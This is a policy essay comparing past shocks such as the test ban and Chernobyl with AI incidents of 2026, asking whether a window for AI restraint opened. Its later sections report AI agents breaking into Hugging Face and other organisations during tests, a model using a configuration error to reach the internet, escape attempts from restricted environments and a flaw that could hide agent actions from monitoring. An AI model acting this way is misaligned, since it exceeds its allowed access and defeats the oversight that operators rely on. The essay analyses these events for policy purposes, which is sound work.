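According to the Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) history *Hot Line Agreements*, the United States listed "failure of communication" among the risks of war in September 1961. It proposed rapid links between heads of government in April 1962, and the Soviet Union made a similar proposal in July. But the Soviet proposal was inseparable from a plan for general disarmament that had no prospect of success. On 12 December, 45 days after the Cuban missile crisis ended, the United States submitted a paper to the standing disarmament committee in Geneva that offered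 a communications link and several other measures, either together or separately. The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, and it took effect the same day, according to the text in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963).

The hotline lasted, although it doesn't count as restraint in the sense used here because it didn't limit any weapons. The United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and the two governments modernised it in 1971, 1984 and 1988.

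The test ban did limit nuclear testing, and it took much longer to prepare. According to the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, negotiations began in May 1955, as the public grew worried about radioactive fallout. The main obstacle was verification. Monitors could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but they could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and the two sides disagreed about inspections. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain submitted two drafts in Geneva, one banning all tests and the other allowing them underground. The Soviet Union rejected both.

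A year later it accepted the limited version. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, and negotiators initialled the text ten days later, according to EBSCO's *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Signed*. The three governments signed it on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October. The treaty's preamble still promised to seek an end to all test explosions "for all time". The United Nations did not adopt a treaty banning all tests until September 1996, and that treaty had not entered into force by August 2026, as EBSCO notes.

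The treaty left out underground tests, which made agreement possible but allowed the competition to continue. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, argues that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. The naval powers had similarly moved from battleships to treaty cruisers after 1922. The treaty did reduce fallout, which had alarmed the public most.

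The missile crisis probably explains the timing of the test ban treaty better than it explains why there was a treaty at all. The public had worried about fallout for years before the crisis, and a draft treaty already existed. But in *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban*, Seaborg, the former chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, traces the trust between the two leaders to the peaceful end of the crisis. That trust could help explain why Khrushchev accepted a treaty in 1963 that his government had refused in 1962.

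### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and radioactive material spread across much of Europe. The Soviet Union did not officially inform the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, until two days later.

The IAEA already had two relevant sets of guidelines. Its governing board had asked for work on emergency assistance in February 1982, which led to the *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984). Guidelines on reporting accidents followed in 1985. According to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, the IAEA had also circulated model agreements on emergency assistance in 1967.

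None of this was binding, because governments had not wanted it to be. *Nuclear Power Safety*, a review by the US Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, describes how the United States tried from 1981 to 1984 to interest other countries in a global convention on emergency response. Some were content with guidelines, and many thought a convention would intrude on national regulation. The accident changed their minds. This is unusually good evidence that a shock can open a window, since the idea, the forum and most of the governments were the same before and after. The Soviet Union's failure to follow the voluntary guidelines had also just shown that they were unreliable.

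On 21 May the IAEA board decided to have experts draft two conventions, one on early notification of accidents and one on assistance. The drafts were ready by mid-August, and member states adopted both on 26 September, exactly five months after the accident. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states and took effect on 27 October, according to the IAEA's treaty record, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The assistance convention took effect on 26 February 1987.

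Both conventions applied only after an accident. A government had to report a release if it might cross a border and be of "radiological safety significance" to another country, but the text did not define that phrase. France and Italy feared that a government could use the undefined phrase to justify the same delay again. The United States replied that a numerical threshold would require instant calculations from poor data and might discourage prompt reporting. The notification convention also left out accidents involving nuclear weapons, although the five nuclear powers promised to report those voluntarily. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, said in the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), "This was the common denominator that was achievable today."

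Austria, Finland and West Germany wanted mandatory safety standards to prevent accidents, with inspectors to check compliance. The United States and many other countries objected that this would infringe their sovereignty, cost too much and push standards down to the lowest that everyone could accept. More than 170 experts examined the idea in November 1986, but by the following spring nobody had made a specific proposal. The window for mandatory standards closed within a year, if it opened at all.

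A treaty on reactor safety came eight years after the Chernobyl accident. In September 1991 the IAEA's members asked for the elements of a convention, and experts met seven times between 1992 and 1994. A conference adopted the text on 17 June 1994, and countries began signing it on 20 September, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995). The convention needed ratification by 22 states, including 17 with a working reactor, and took effect on 24 October 1996.

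The Convention on Nuclear Safety obliges countries to apply general principles and to submit regular reports for other members to review, but it sets no detailed standards. Whether it belongs to the Chernobyl window is debatable. By 1994 the Soviet Union had broken up, and the State Department valued the convention partly as a way to put pressure on countries that still ran older Soviet-designed reactors. The accident gave countries a reason for concern, but later political change made the treaty possible.

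### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and more than 160,000 people had to leave nearby towns. This time a forum and a treaty existed, but governments had not agreed on a text to strengthen the treaty.

IAEA members did endorse an action plan in September 2011, and nearly all the convention's members with nuclear plants carried out or promised new safety assessments. In December 2013, 33 months after the accident, Switzerland made the first formal proposal to change the convention. According to IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), it would have added one paragraph requiring countries to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one occurred, to avoid releases "causing long-term off-site contamination". The same objectives would have applied to existing plants.

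In spring 2014 two-thirds of the members voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposed amendment. A working group met eight times to prepare, but the participants wanted to decide by consensus and could not reach one. The United States and Russia opposed the amendment, according to diplomats quoted in Reuters' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*. On 9 February 2015, almost four years after the accident, the conference adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead.

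The declaration kept the Swiss objective for new plants, but as a principle to guide governments "as appropriate". It called for regular assessments of existing plants and for improvements that were "reasonably practicable or achievable". Member governments also agreed to report on their progress at future review meetings. ENSI, the Swiss nuclear regulator, called this a success for Switzerland in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. That is fair as far as the ideas go, but the declaration dropped the legal obligation.

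Opponents of the amendment argued that national parliaments would take a long time to ratify it, while a declaration could apply at once (Nasralla, 2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*). The original convention took effect 28 months after its adoption, so this worry was reasonable. The conference's president also feared that an amendment would leave members under two sets of rules.

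An earlier draft might have failed too, because the United States had resisted binding safety standards after Chernobyl and the 1994 convention did not include them. The action plan and the national assessments may also have reduced the pressure for a new legal duty, because governments could point to them as evidence that they had responded.

### The financial crisis of 2008

The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008. Eighteen days later the United States enacted a rescue programme of up to $700 billion for the financial system. According to gabsherm's blog post *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the programme's terms came largely from a three-page Treasury proposal written months earlier. The rescue gave banks money but did little to limit what they could do.

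The limits took longer, until 21 July 2010, when President Barack Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act. It gave regulators new powers over large banks, restricted banks' trading for their own profit and created an agency to protect consumers. Some of its ideas were older than the crisis. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed a consumer agency in 2007. But Congress still had to write and negotiate most of a very long law, and it left many details to regulators.

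International rules followed in December 2010, when the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, published the Basel III standards. These raised the minimum amount of shareholders' money that banks had to hold to absorb losses, from 2 to 4.5 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. The standards apply to a country's banks only once that country writes them into its own rules, and banks had until 2019 to meet all the original requirements. The long transition made the new minimum easier for banks to accept.

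Chatham House, a British policy institute, credits the reforms partly to the fact that central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies already existed when the crisis began. All the major economies were also suffering at the same time, and officials broadly understood how the panic had spread. However, poorer countries had little influence over the resulting rules.

On 24 May 2018 President Donald Trump signed a law that weakened part of Dodd-Frank. It raised the threshold at which banks automatically faced stricter federal supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, although the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to some banks below that level. The consumer agency and most of the rules for the very largest banks survived. The full set of American limits had lasted just under eight years.

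### The cases compared

| Shock | Draft beforehand | Forum beforehand | First binding result | Later extension or reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | No | No, the UN commission dates from January 1946 | None | Baruch Plan dead by early 1947 |
| Missile crisis, ended 28 October 1962 | Yes, for the hotline and the test ban | Yes, the Geneva committee | Hotline after 8 months, test ban signed after 9 | Hotline modernised three times; full test ban adopted in 1996 but not in force |
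| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | Yes, as voluntary guidelines | Yes, the IAEA | Two conventions adopted after 5 months | Convention on Nuclear Safety adopted in 1994 |
| Lehman collapse, 15 September 2008 | In part | Yes, several | Dodd-Frank after 22 months | Basel III in December 2010; partial American rollback in 2018 |
| Fukushima, 11 March 2011 | No, the Swiss text dates from December 2013 | Yes, the IAEA and the convention | None | Non-binding declaration after 47 months |

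As with the 1922 treaty, these intervals are only minimums, and the table doesn't show whether a second agreement was still possible in 1964 or 1987. The outcomes on mandatory reactor standards and a full test ban suggest that governments may be willing to accept one measure but not a stronger one at the same moment, so a shock may open a separate window for each proposal.

### What went with speed

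The size of a shock explains little about whether an agreement follows. The bomb at Hiroshima killed tens of thousands of people and led to no agreement, while newspapers put the deaths from Chernobyl at 31 when governments adopted the conventions. According to Chatham House, COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts but led to few lasting international arrangements for handling similar threats.

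Existing institutions probably help, since the two fastest results came from forums that were already at work. But the IAEA was available after both Chernobyl and Fukushima, with opposite results. Explaining outcomes by the strength of institutions also risks circular reasoning. Chatham House attributes the failure over COVID-19 partly to the weakness of the World Health Organization, which had no enforcement power. But the IAEA had no regulatory power in 1986 either, and governments still managed to agree there.

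Narrow aims have the best support as an explanation for quick agreement, because some of the evidence compares proposals made in the same forum after the same shock. In 1986 governments quickly accepted a duty to report nuclear accidents but refused a duty to meet safety standards. In 1963 they agreed within days to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, after failing for five years to agree on a complete ban.

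Narrow proposals can still fail, though. The Swiss amendment was a single paragraph, and it failed. It would have applied to plants that were already running, where safety improvements can be expensive. The hotline and the notification convention cost their members very little. A proposal's chances seem to depend on how much it costs the governments whose consent it needs, which is close to Downs's point that enthusiasm fades when people learn the price. The bank reforms are a partial exception. They imposed real costs, but mainly on an industry that had just needed rescuing, and they took longer than any of the other binding results.

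Five cases are not enough to separate these explanations fully, because the missile crisis and Chernobyl each had a draft, a forum and a proposal that required little sacrifice from governments, while Hiroshima had none of these at the start. Negotiators may also prepare drafts mainly for measures they expect governments to accept. An early draft would then be partly a sign that agreement was easy and only partly a cause of it.

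### Shocks that led to nothing

Any list like this one has a selection problem. People remember the shocks that led to treaties, because the treaties are reminders of them, and forget many of the others. If twenty comparable shocks produced four treaties, someone who remembered only those four and one famous failure would think that 80 per cent of shocks lead to treaties, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

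The table includes Hiroshima and Fukushima because, without them, every shock in it would have led to a binding result within two years, and having a forum would appear to guarantee success. But deliberately adding two failures does not make the sample representative, so three successes out of five cannot be used to estimate how often shocks lead to limits. Both failures are also famous, and a typical failure is probably one that few people outside the field remember.

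The WannaCry attack of May 2017 may be closer to that. Within a day, the malicious software, which locked files for ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Britain changed how it handled such emergencies, but Chatham House found that the attack led to little international governance, because no institution had the authority or a procedure ready.

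The opposite error is to credit a shock with an agreement that would have come anyway. The test ban had been under negotiation for more than seven years when the missile crisis began, and might have come in some form without it. A fairer test would take every shock above a fixed size, such as all nuclear accidents above a given severity, and record what governments did in the following five years. It would also compare those periods with years without a shock, such as those of the American campaign of 1981 to 1984, to show how often the same proposals succeed in ordinary times.

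## Have the AI incidents of 2026 opened a window, and is it still open?

The AI incidents of 2026 may have opened a window for narrow measures, such as a channel for reporting accidents, but there is little sign that they opened one for limits on how companies train their most capable models. By early December, less than five months after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, no government appears to have adopted a binding limit in response. The American and Chinese presidents had discussed AI at two meetings in a row and reportedly reached one understanding about a limit, an unwritten one on military use.

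### The wave of 2023 to 2025

Political interest in the dangers of advanced AI had already risen and fallen once. In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories did. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Britain then hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration there acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

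The wave of 2023 was a reaction to what the new models could do, not to a disaster, so it did not follow a shock in the sense used here.

The change of tone was obvious by February 2025, when France hosted the next full summit in the series and called it the AI Action Summit. Whittlestone recalls in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that the American vice president, JD Vance, told the audience, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. Whittlestone suggests several reasons for the shift, including changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense that countries were racing each other. Competing priorities are part of Downs's explanation for fading interest, but the other two reasons are closer to what ended naval limitation.

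The wave lasted almost 23 months, from the first open letter to Vance's speech. The main American rule of the period was President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Some things survived, as Downs would have expected. Britain kept the AI Safety Institute it had set up around the Bletchley summit, but renamed it the AI Security Institute in the month of the Paris summit. The European Union's AI Act, which places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, came into force in 2024. The European Commission had proposed it in 2021, so the wave of 2023 influenced an existing draft.

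### From July to September 2026

The events of 2026 were different because something harmful had happened. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026).

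The responses differed a good deal in how much they committed anyone to:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | AI company employees publish an open letter | Statement |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some of its training | Company decision |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publishes an essay calling for a slower pace | Statement, with one voluntary pledge |
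| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training again after another incident | Company decision |
| 25 September | The United States and China announce an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Agreement to talk |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord at the White House | Voluntary pledge |
| 16 November | The US Commerce Department tightens China's access to AI chips | Binding rule, aimed at a rival |
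| 19 November | Trump and Xi Jinping reportedly agree that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | Unwritten understanding |

Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Yeni Şafak (September 2026) reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to do the same. Coordination between companies and between governments would also have restrained rivals, but neither man could deliver that alone.

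Under the White House accord, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press (September 2026) described this as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that backs out would risk embarrassment but no penalty.

### The training pauses

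OpenAI's pauses were short. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August measures to the break-in and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources towards safety. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

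The September pause followed a similar failure, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

In that time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that an earlier review by two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

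OpenAI did change how it works. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company said it now trained frontier models without live internet access and monitored every internal use of them that involved tools. It was also still holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of the type it had paused.

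These changes may reduce the danger more than a longer pause would have. But they are not restraint in the sense used here, because OpenAI has no agreement with anyone to keep them and can drop them at any time. The company paused to fix particular faults, so it had no reason to stay paused once it thought they were fixed. A limit that rivals also accepted would have required a different reason for stopping and a way for the companies to check on each other.

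### Did the talks between Washington and Beijing take place?

At least one round did. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the two governments held a first dialogue during trade talks in the United States, before the September summit. udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on a Taiwanese news site, names the chairmen as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. After the summit the White House promised another meeting by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. (The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence".)

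It is unclear whether that second meeting happened. udn reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. By early December, neither government appears to have reported that the meeting took place or was postponed. udn also describes the original promise more loosely, as a meeting in the last quarter of the year, so a December meeting would not necessarily be late.

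The plans for the dialogue were modest but specific. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the talks "a work in progress" with nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

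Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He called this one of the main achievements of the trip (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

The US-Chinese agreement on human control of military AI would be restraint if both governments carried it out, since it limits how they use a capability. There is reason for doubt, because neither side included it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and the Chinese version was broader and vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency as reporting that Xi wanted the two countries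 to "ensure that AI remains under human control", with no mention of military operations.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that nobody has explained what counts as a major action or how either government would check on the other. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that Washington has not said whether a commander would approve a whole operation once or each strike in it.

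Centrum.cz also reports that Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That was twenty months before the break-in at Hugging Face, when political interest in AI safety was falling. The new understanding is similar but covers more kinds of military action. The earlier agreement suggests that the two governments might have reached the new one without any shock.

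### Binding rules

The binding American measure of the autumn came on 16 November, when the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations can rent. This limits what a rival can build without limiting American laboratories, so its purpose is closer to competition than to restraint.

In June, before the break-in, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability in military uses of AI. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that neither had passed by late November. On 30 September, the day after the White House accord, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

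Other rules were already on their way before July. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). Lawmakers finished it before the incidents, so it cannot be a result of them.

In the EU, a law that came into force on 27 July postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The break-in, then only two weeks old, didn't stop the postponement. But the postponement had been under discussion since the previous year, so it doesn't show that Europeans had lost interest in the break-in.

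### What attention data can show

The best series of polls on AI predates the incidents. The Pew Research Center asks members of a randomly recruited panel whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share of American adults who said they were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent by August 2023, when Pew published *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*. It was still 50 per cent in June 2025, according to *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025).

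So public concern hardly fell between the Bletchley summit and the months after the Paris one, although governments had shifted their focus. Opinion and attention diverged in a similar way in the pollution polls of the 1970s. But Pew's question is broad, so someone worried about jobs or fake videos would give the same answer as someone worried about losing control of advanced systems. It also doesn't measure how much people think about AI. Prices, immigration and health care usually rank far above AI when pollsters ask people to name the country's biggest problems.

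Estimating the half-life of the 2026 surge would require figures from before July, from the weeks after the break-in and from the autumn, all collected in the same way. Polls taken every few months would miss a rapid fall. Google's public search data are frequent enough, but they show a term's popularity only relative to its own peak in the chosen period. Two terms with identical curves may therefore have very different numbers of searches.

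Counting news stories also has problems here. The American government began calling AI "SI" during the period, and some outlets followed. VOA used "SI" in its report on the Shenzhen meeting, so a count of stories containing "AI" could fall while coverage stayed the same. Other AI news could also inflate the count. In November, much of it concerned chip exports and spying allegations around the chip maker Nvidia, which have little to do with agents that escape from tests. Total AI coverage can therefore keep rising while a new problem replaces an old one in the news.

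In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the break-in, as Axios (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. In late November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced development, saying that this "can't wait until 2027". These examples show that some legislators were still interested more than four months after the break-in, but not whether their number was growing.

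### Which of Downs's stages is this?

The evidence does not fit any one stage. Wang's essay and Ansari's response look like alarmed discovery, though without the confidence that a solution is near. Trump's comments sounded more like the stage of realizing the cost. After the Shenzhen summit he said he was open to "reasonable" regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. But Downs's stages describe the public, and a president's worry about share values is poor evidence of what voters have learned about the cost of restraint.

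Two of Downs's conditions for a fading issue seem to hold. Few people had suffered directly from the incidents, and companies and their customers benefit greatly from the technology that caused them. His remaining condition, that the problem is not exciting, probably does not hold. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A series of these cases could keep people interested longer than the July break-in alone would, or it could make such incidents seem normal.

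### Open, closed or never there

The main evidence that the window has closed is how quickly companies and governments went back to competing. Training resumed within weeks, Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that the United States "must stay ahead". But even the Chernobyl conventions took five months, and the naval treaty took more than three years. The break-in at Hugging Face will not be five months old until mid-December, so a lack of results by early December is weak evidence that none will come.

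There is a better case that no window ever opened for limits on frontier development. Chatham House argues that a crisis leads to lasting governance when people see it as a shared problem, someone has recognized authority to act, a procedure is ready, and the main parties' incentives align. The two presidents had the authority, and by September they had a forum, but the other conditions were mostly missing.

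Four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Bessent told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". He concluded that the remedy was a stronger American laboratory, which is the obvious answer if the danger is foreign. A limit on all laboratories makes sense only to someone who thinks their own country's models are dangerous too.

Officials in both countries had also rejected a general slowdown. The Russian report *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, from sia.ru, quotes Gao Wen, a member of a Chinese government advisory committee on AI, as opposing restrictions that hold back development. It adds that Trump opposed the slowdown American AI executives had asked for because he did not want to lose the lead to China. Both governments want the capability more after seeing what it can do, which resembles Stalin's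 position after Hiroshima more than that of the naval powers in 1921.

Gao made one exception, accepting restrictions on systems that might go beyond the limits of their design or change their own goals. That describes the risk at issue fairly well, and it is narrower than a general limit on training. After Shenzhen, Trump also said that both he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though in September he had been reluctant to add any new guardrails. His wording may mean little, but it moved towards regulation during months when a closing window should have moved it away.

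The incident could therefore count only in a limited way as a warning shot, meaning an incident serious enough to change policy but not so serious that it prevents a response. It changed one company's practices and probably helped create a channel for reporting serious incidents. After Chernobyl, governments also accepted a duty to report accidents but refused common safety standards. Similarly, a window now seems to be open for reporting and for exchanging test methods, but there is no comparable evidence of one for limits on training.

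Even the narrow window depends on other business between the two countries, because the AI dialogue takes place within the trade talks. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry said in September it wanted to continue the dialogue, though with the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported that Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China on 25 November, two days before the dialogue's expected date. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

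The trade talks may also help, because they give the leaders a reason to keep meeting. Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year within days, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), and their armed forces were working on a separate memorandum to prevent accidents.

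## When should AI agreements be drafted, proposed and signed?

The record of past shocks supports drafting AI agreements before the next one, because the quickest results came from texts that already existed. It also gives some reason to propose them early, since governments can return in a crisis to a proposal they rejected in ordinary times and use it as their draft. Signing is harder to time. Governments may accept an undemanding measure, such as a duty to report incidents, at almost any point, but a limit on training probably needs a larger shock, or leaders who think their own country's models are dangerous. People who work on AI policy disagree about how much to rely on such a shock and whether the weeks after it are a good time to make rules.

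### The case for preparing

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for preparation. This Chatham House report, published less than four months before the break-in at Hugging Face, recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements that governments could bring out in a crisis instead of negotiating from scratch. States would settle the main obligations and the wording in advance, and rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible. They would also divide the text into modules, so that negotiators could choose the parts that suited the crisis. Chatham House thinks settling the text is easier in calm times because a government can agree on the content without yet agreeing to sign it.

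Its main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate, to an existing treaty on the ozone layer. A full American-led draft was ready years before other governments were, so a finished text can still be useful years later. But no sudden disaster prompted the amendment, so it is weaker evidence about what happens after a shock.

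gabsherm gives an example closer to AI. An American commission on cyber security published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the large hack known as SolarWinds became public in 2020. A law on reporting cyber incidents later drew heavily on them. Congress did not pass it until 2022, however, so having the ideas ready did not make the response fast.

A memo posted online as *You, yes you, need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* applies the same reasoning to advocacy groups. It argues that officials have no time to think in a crisis and fall back on what they already know, as Ben Bernanke did in 2008 when, as head of the US Federal Reserve, he drew on his research into the Great Depression. It therefore recommends that every AI organisation keep a list of specific tasks for the one to three crises it thinks most likely, and update it twice a year. The memo's author has heard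 second-hand that such planning helped some people respond to the Hugging Face break-in.

A draft can look more finished than it is. Chatham House suggests leaving enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments decide whether to approve the text, but disputes over enforcement and inspections sank the Baruch Plan and delayed the test ban. The 1921 precedent is also less encouraging than it first seems, because Hughes's finished plan came from one government and the other delegations had not agreed to any of it. Still, if negotiators settle the easier questions before a short window opens, they can spend more of it on the hard ones.

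### The case against waiting

Other writers worry that people who prepare for a shock will end up waiting for one. *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a halt to frontier AI, argues that a clear warning may never come. On this view, an AI able to escape human control for good would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any disaster that people survived would come from a weaker system, and companies could say that the solution was to build a better one. The supplement compares this to COVID-19, after which research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely without restriction, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak.

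A shock may also arrive without anyone connecting it to AI. Leicht points out in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that the victims of a cyberattack notice the power cuts first, and investigators may establish only much later how much an AI helped. Elmore imagines in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that an AI kills several thousand patients in intensive care. Hospitals at first blame power cuts or faulty software, and much of the public has moved on by the time anyone finds the true cause.

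*Warning shots for AI existential risk* turns these worries into eight criteria. Among other things, the event has to come early enough for a response, and people have to attribute it to AI and turn against further development because of it. A pandemic that someone created with an AI's help would be hard to attribute to AI. An attack on power or water supplies would be easier to notice, but the most likely reaction would be to use more AI for defence, much as Bessent called for a stronger American laboratory in November.

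In a study cited in *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, sceptics expected that a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction only from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent. But they were predicting their own reactions, and a government can accept a rule against smaller disasters without believing that extinction is likely.

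The best reply to these writers is that campaigners have already tried acting without a disaster. None of the leading laboratories stopped training after the 2023 open letter, but OpenAI paused some of its training within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. So a shock may work better than argument alone, even if it is unreliable.

Warnings about jobs and children may be another way to create public demand. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that these warnings had the most potential to mobilise them, while warnings about extinction did worst in every demographic group. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until the press reported suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. But voters who respond to these concerns would probably ask for child-safety or employment rules first. Leicht likewise expects a shock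 about jobs to bring unions and employers into the debate and to push aside the people who now work on frontier AI.

These writers agree that advocates should write proposals, explain the risk and get to know officials now. It is less clear whether they should hold anything back. One commenter on Elmore's post suggested keeping some proposals in reserve, and avoiding claims that might reduce advocates' influence now but would sound reasonable once a window opened. Elmore agreed but replied that nobody can step in after a big event without earlier groundwork.

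The nuclear record suggests that it is better to propose agreements early. The American campaign of 1981 to 1984 for a convention on nuclear emergencies failed, but governments accepted voluntary guidelines instead, which experts used as a starting point in 1986.

### The danger of acting at the peak

A political window can also produce bad policy. According to gabsherm, surveillance proposals that had lacked enough political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. If Anyone Builds It also cites the invasion of Iraq, a country largely unrelated to the attacks whose government some American officials already wanted to overthrow.

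The people behind these decisions were well prepared, so preparation doesn't protect anyone from bad rules. Whoever has a plan ready has the advantage in a crisis. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists in the United States, so the industry is likely to have its own drafts ready when the next shock comes.

Leicht thinks the first response is the hardest to correct. He compares it to the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that German forces went around in 1940. Once politicians have taken positions and passed laws, a later and more relevant shock may change little. One commenter on the February 2020 memo expects that a wave of hacking with freely downloadable models will prompt calls to ban those models. Such a ban would not address failures like the July break-in, which involved a laboratory's own agents.

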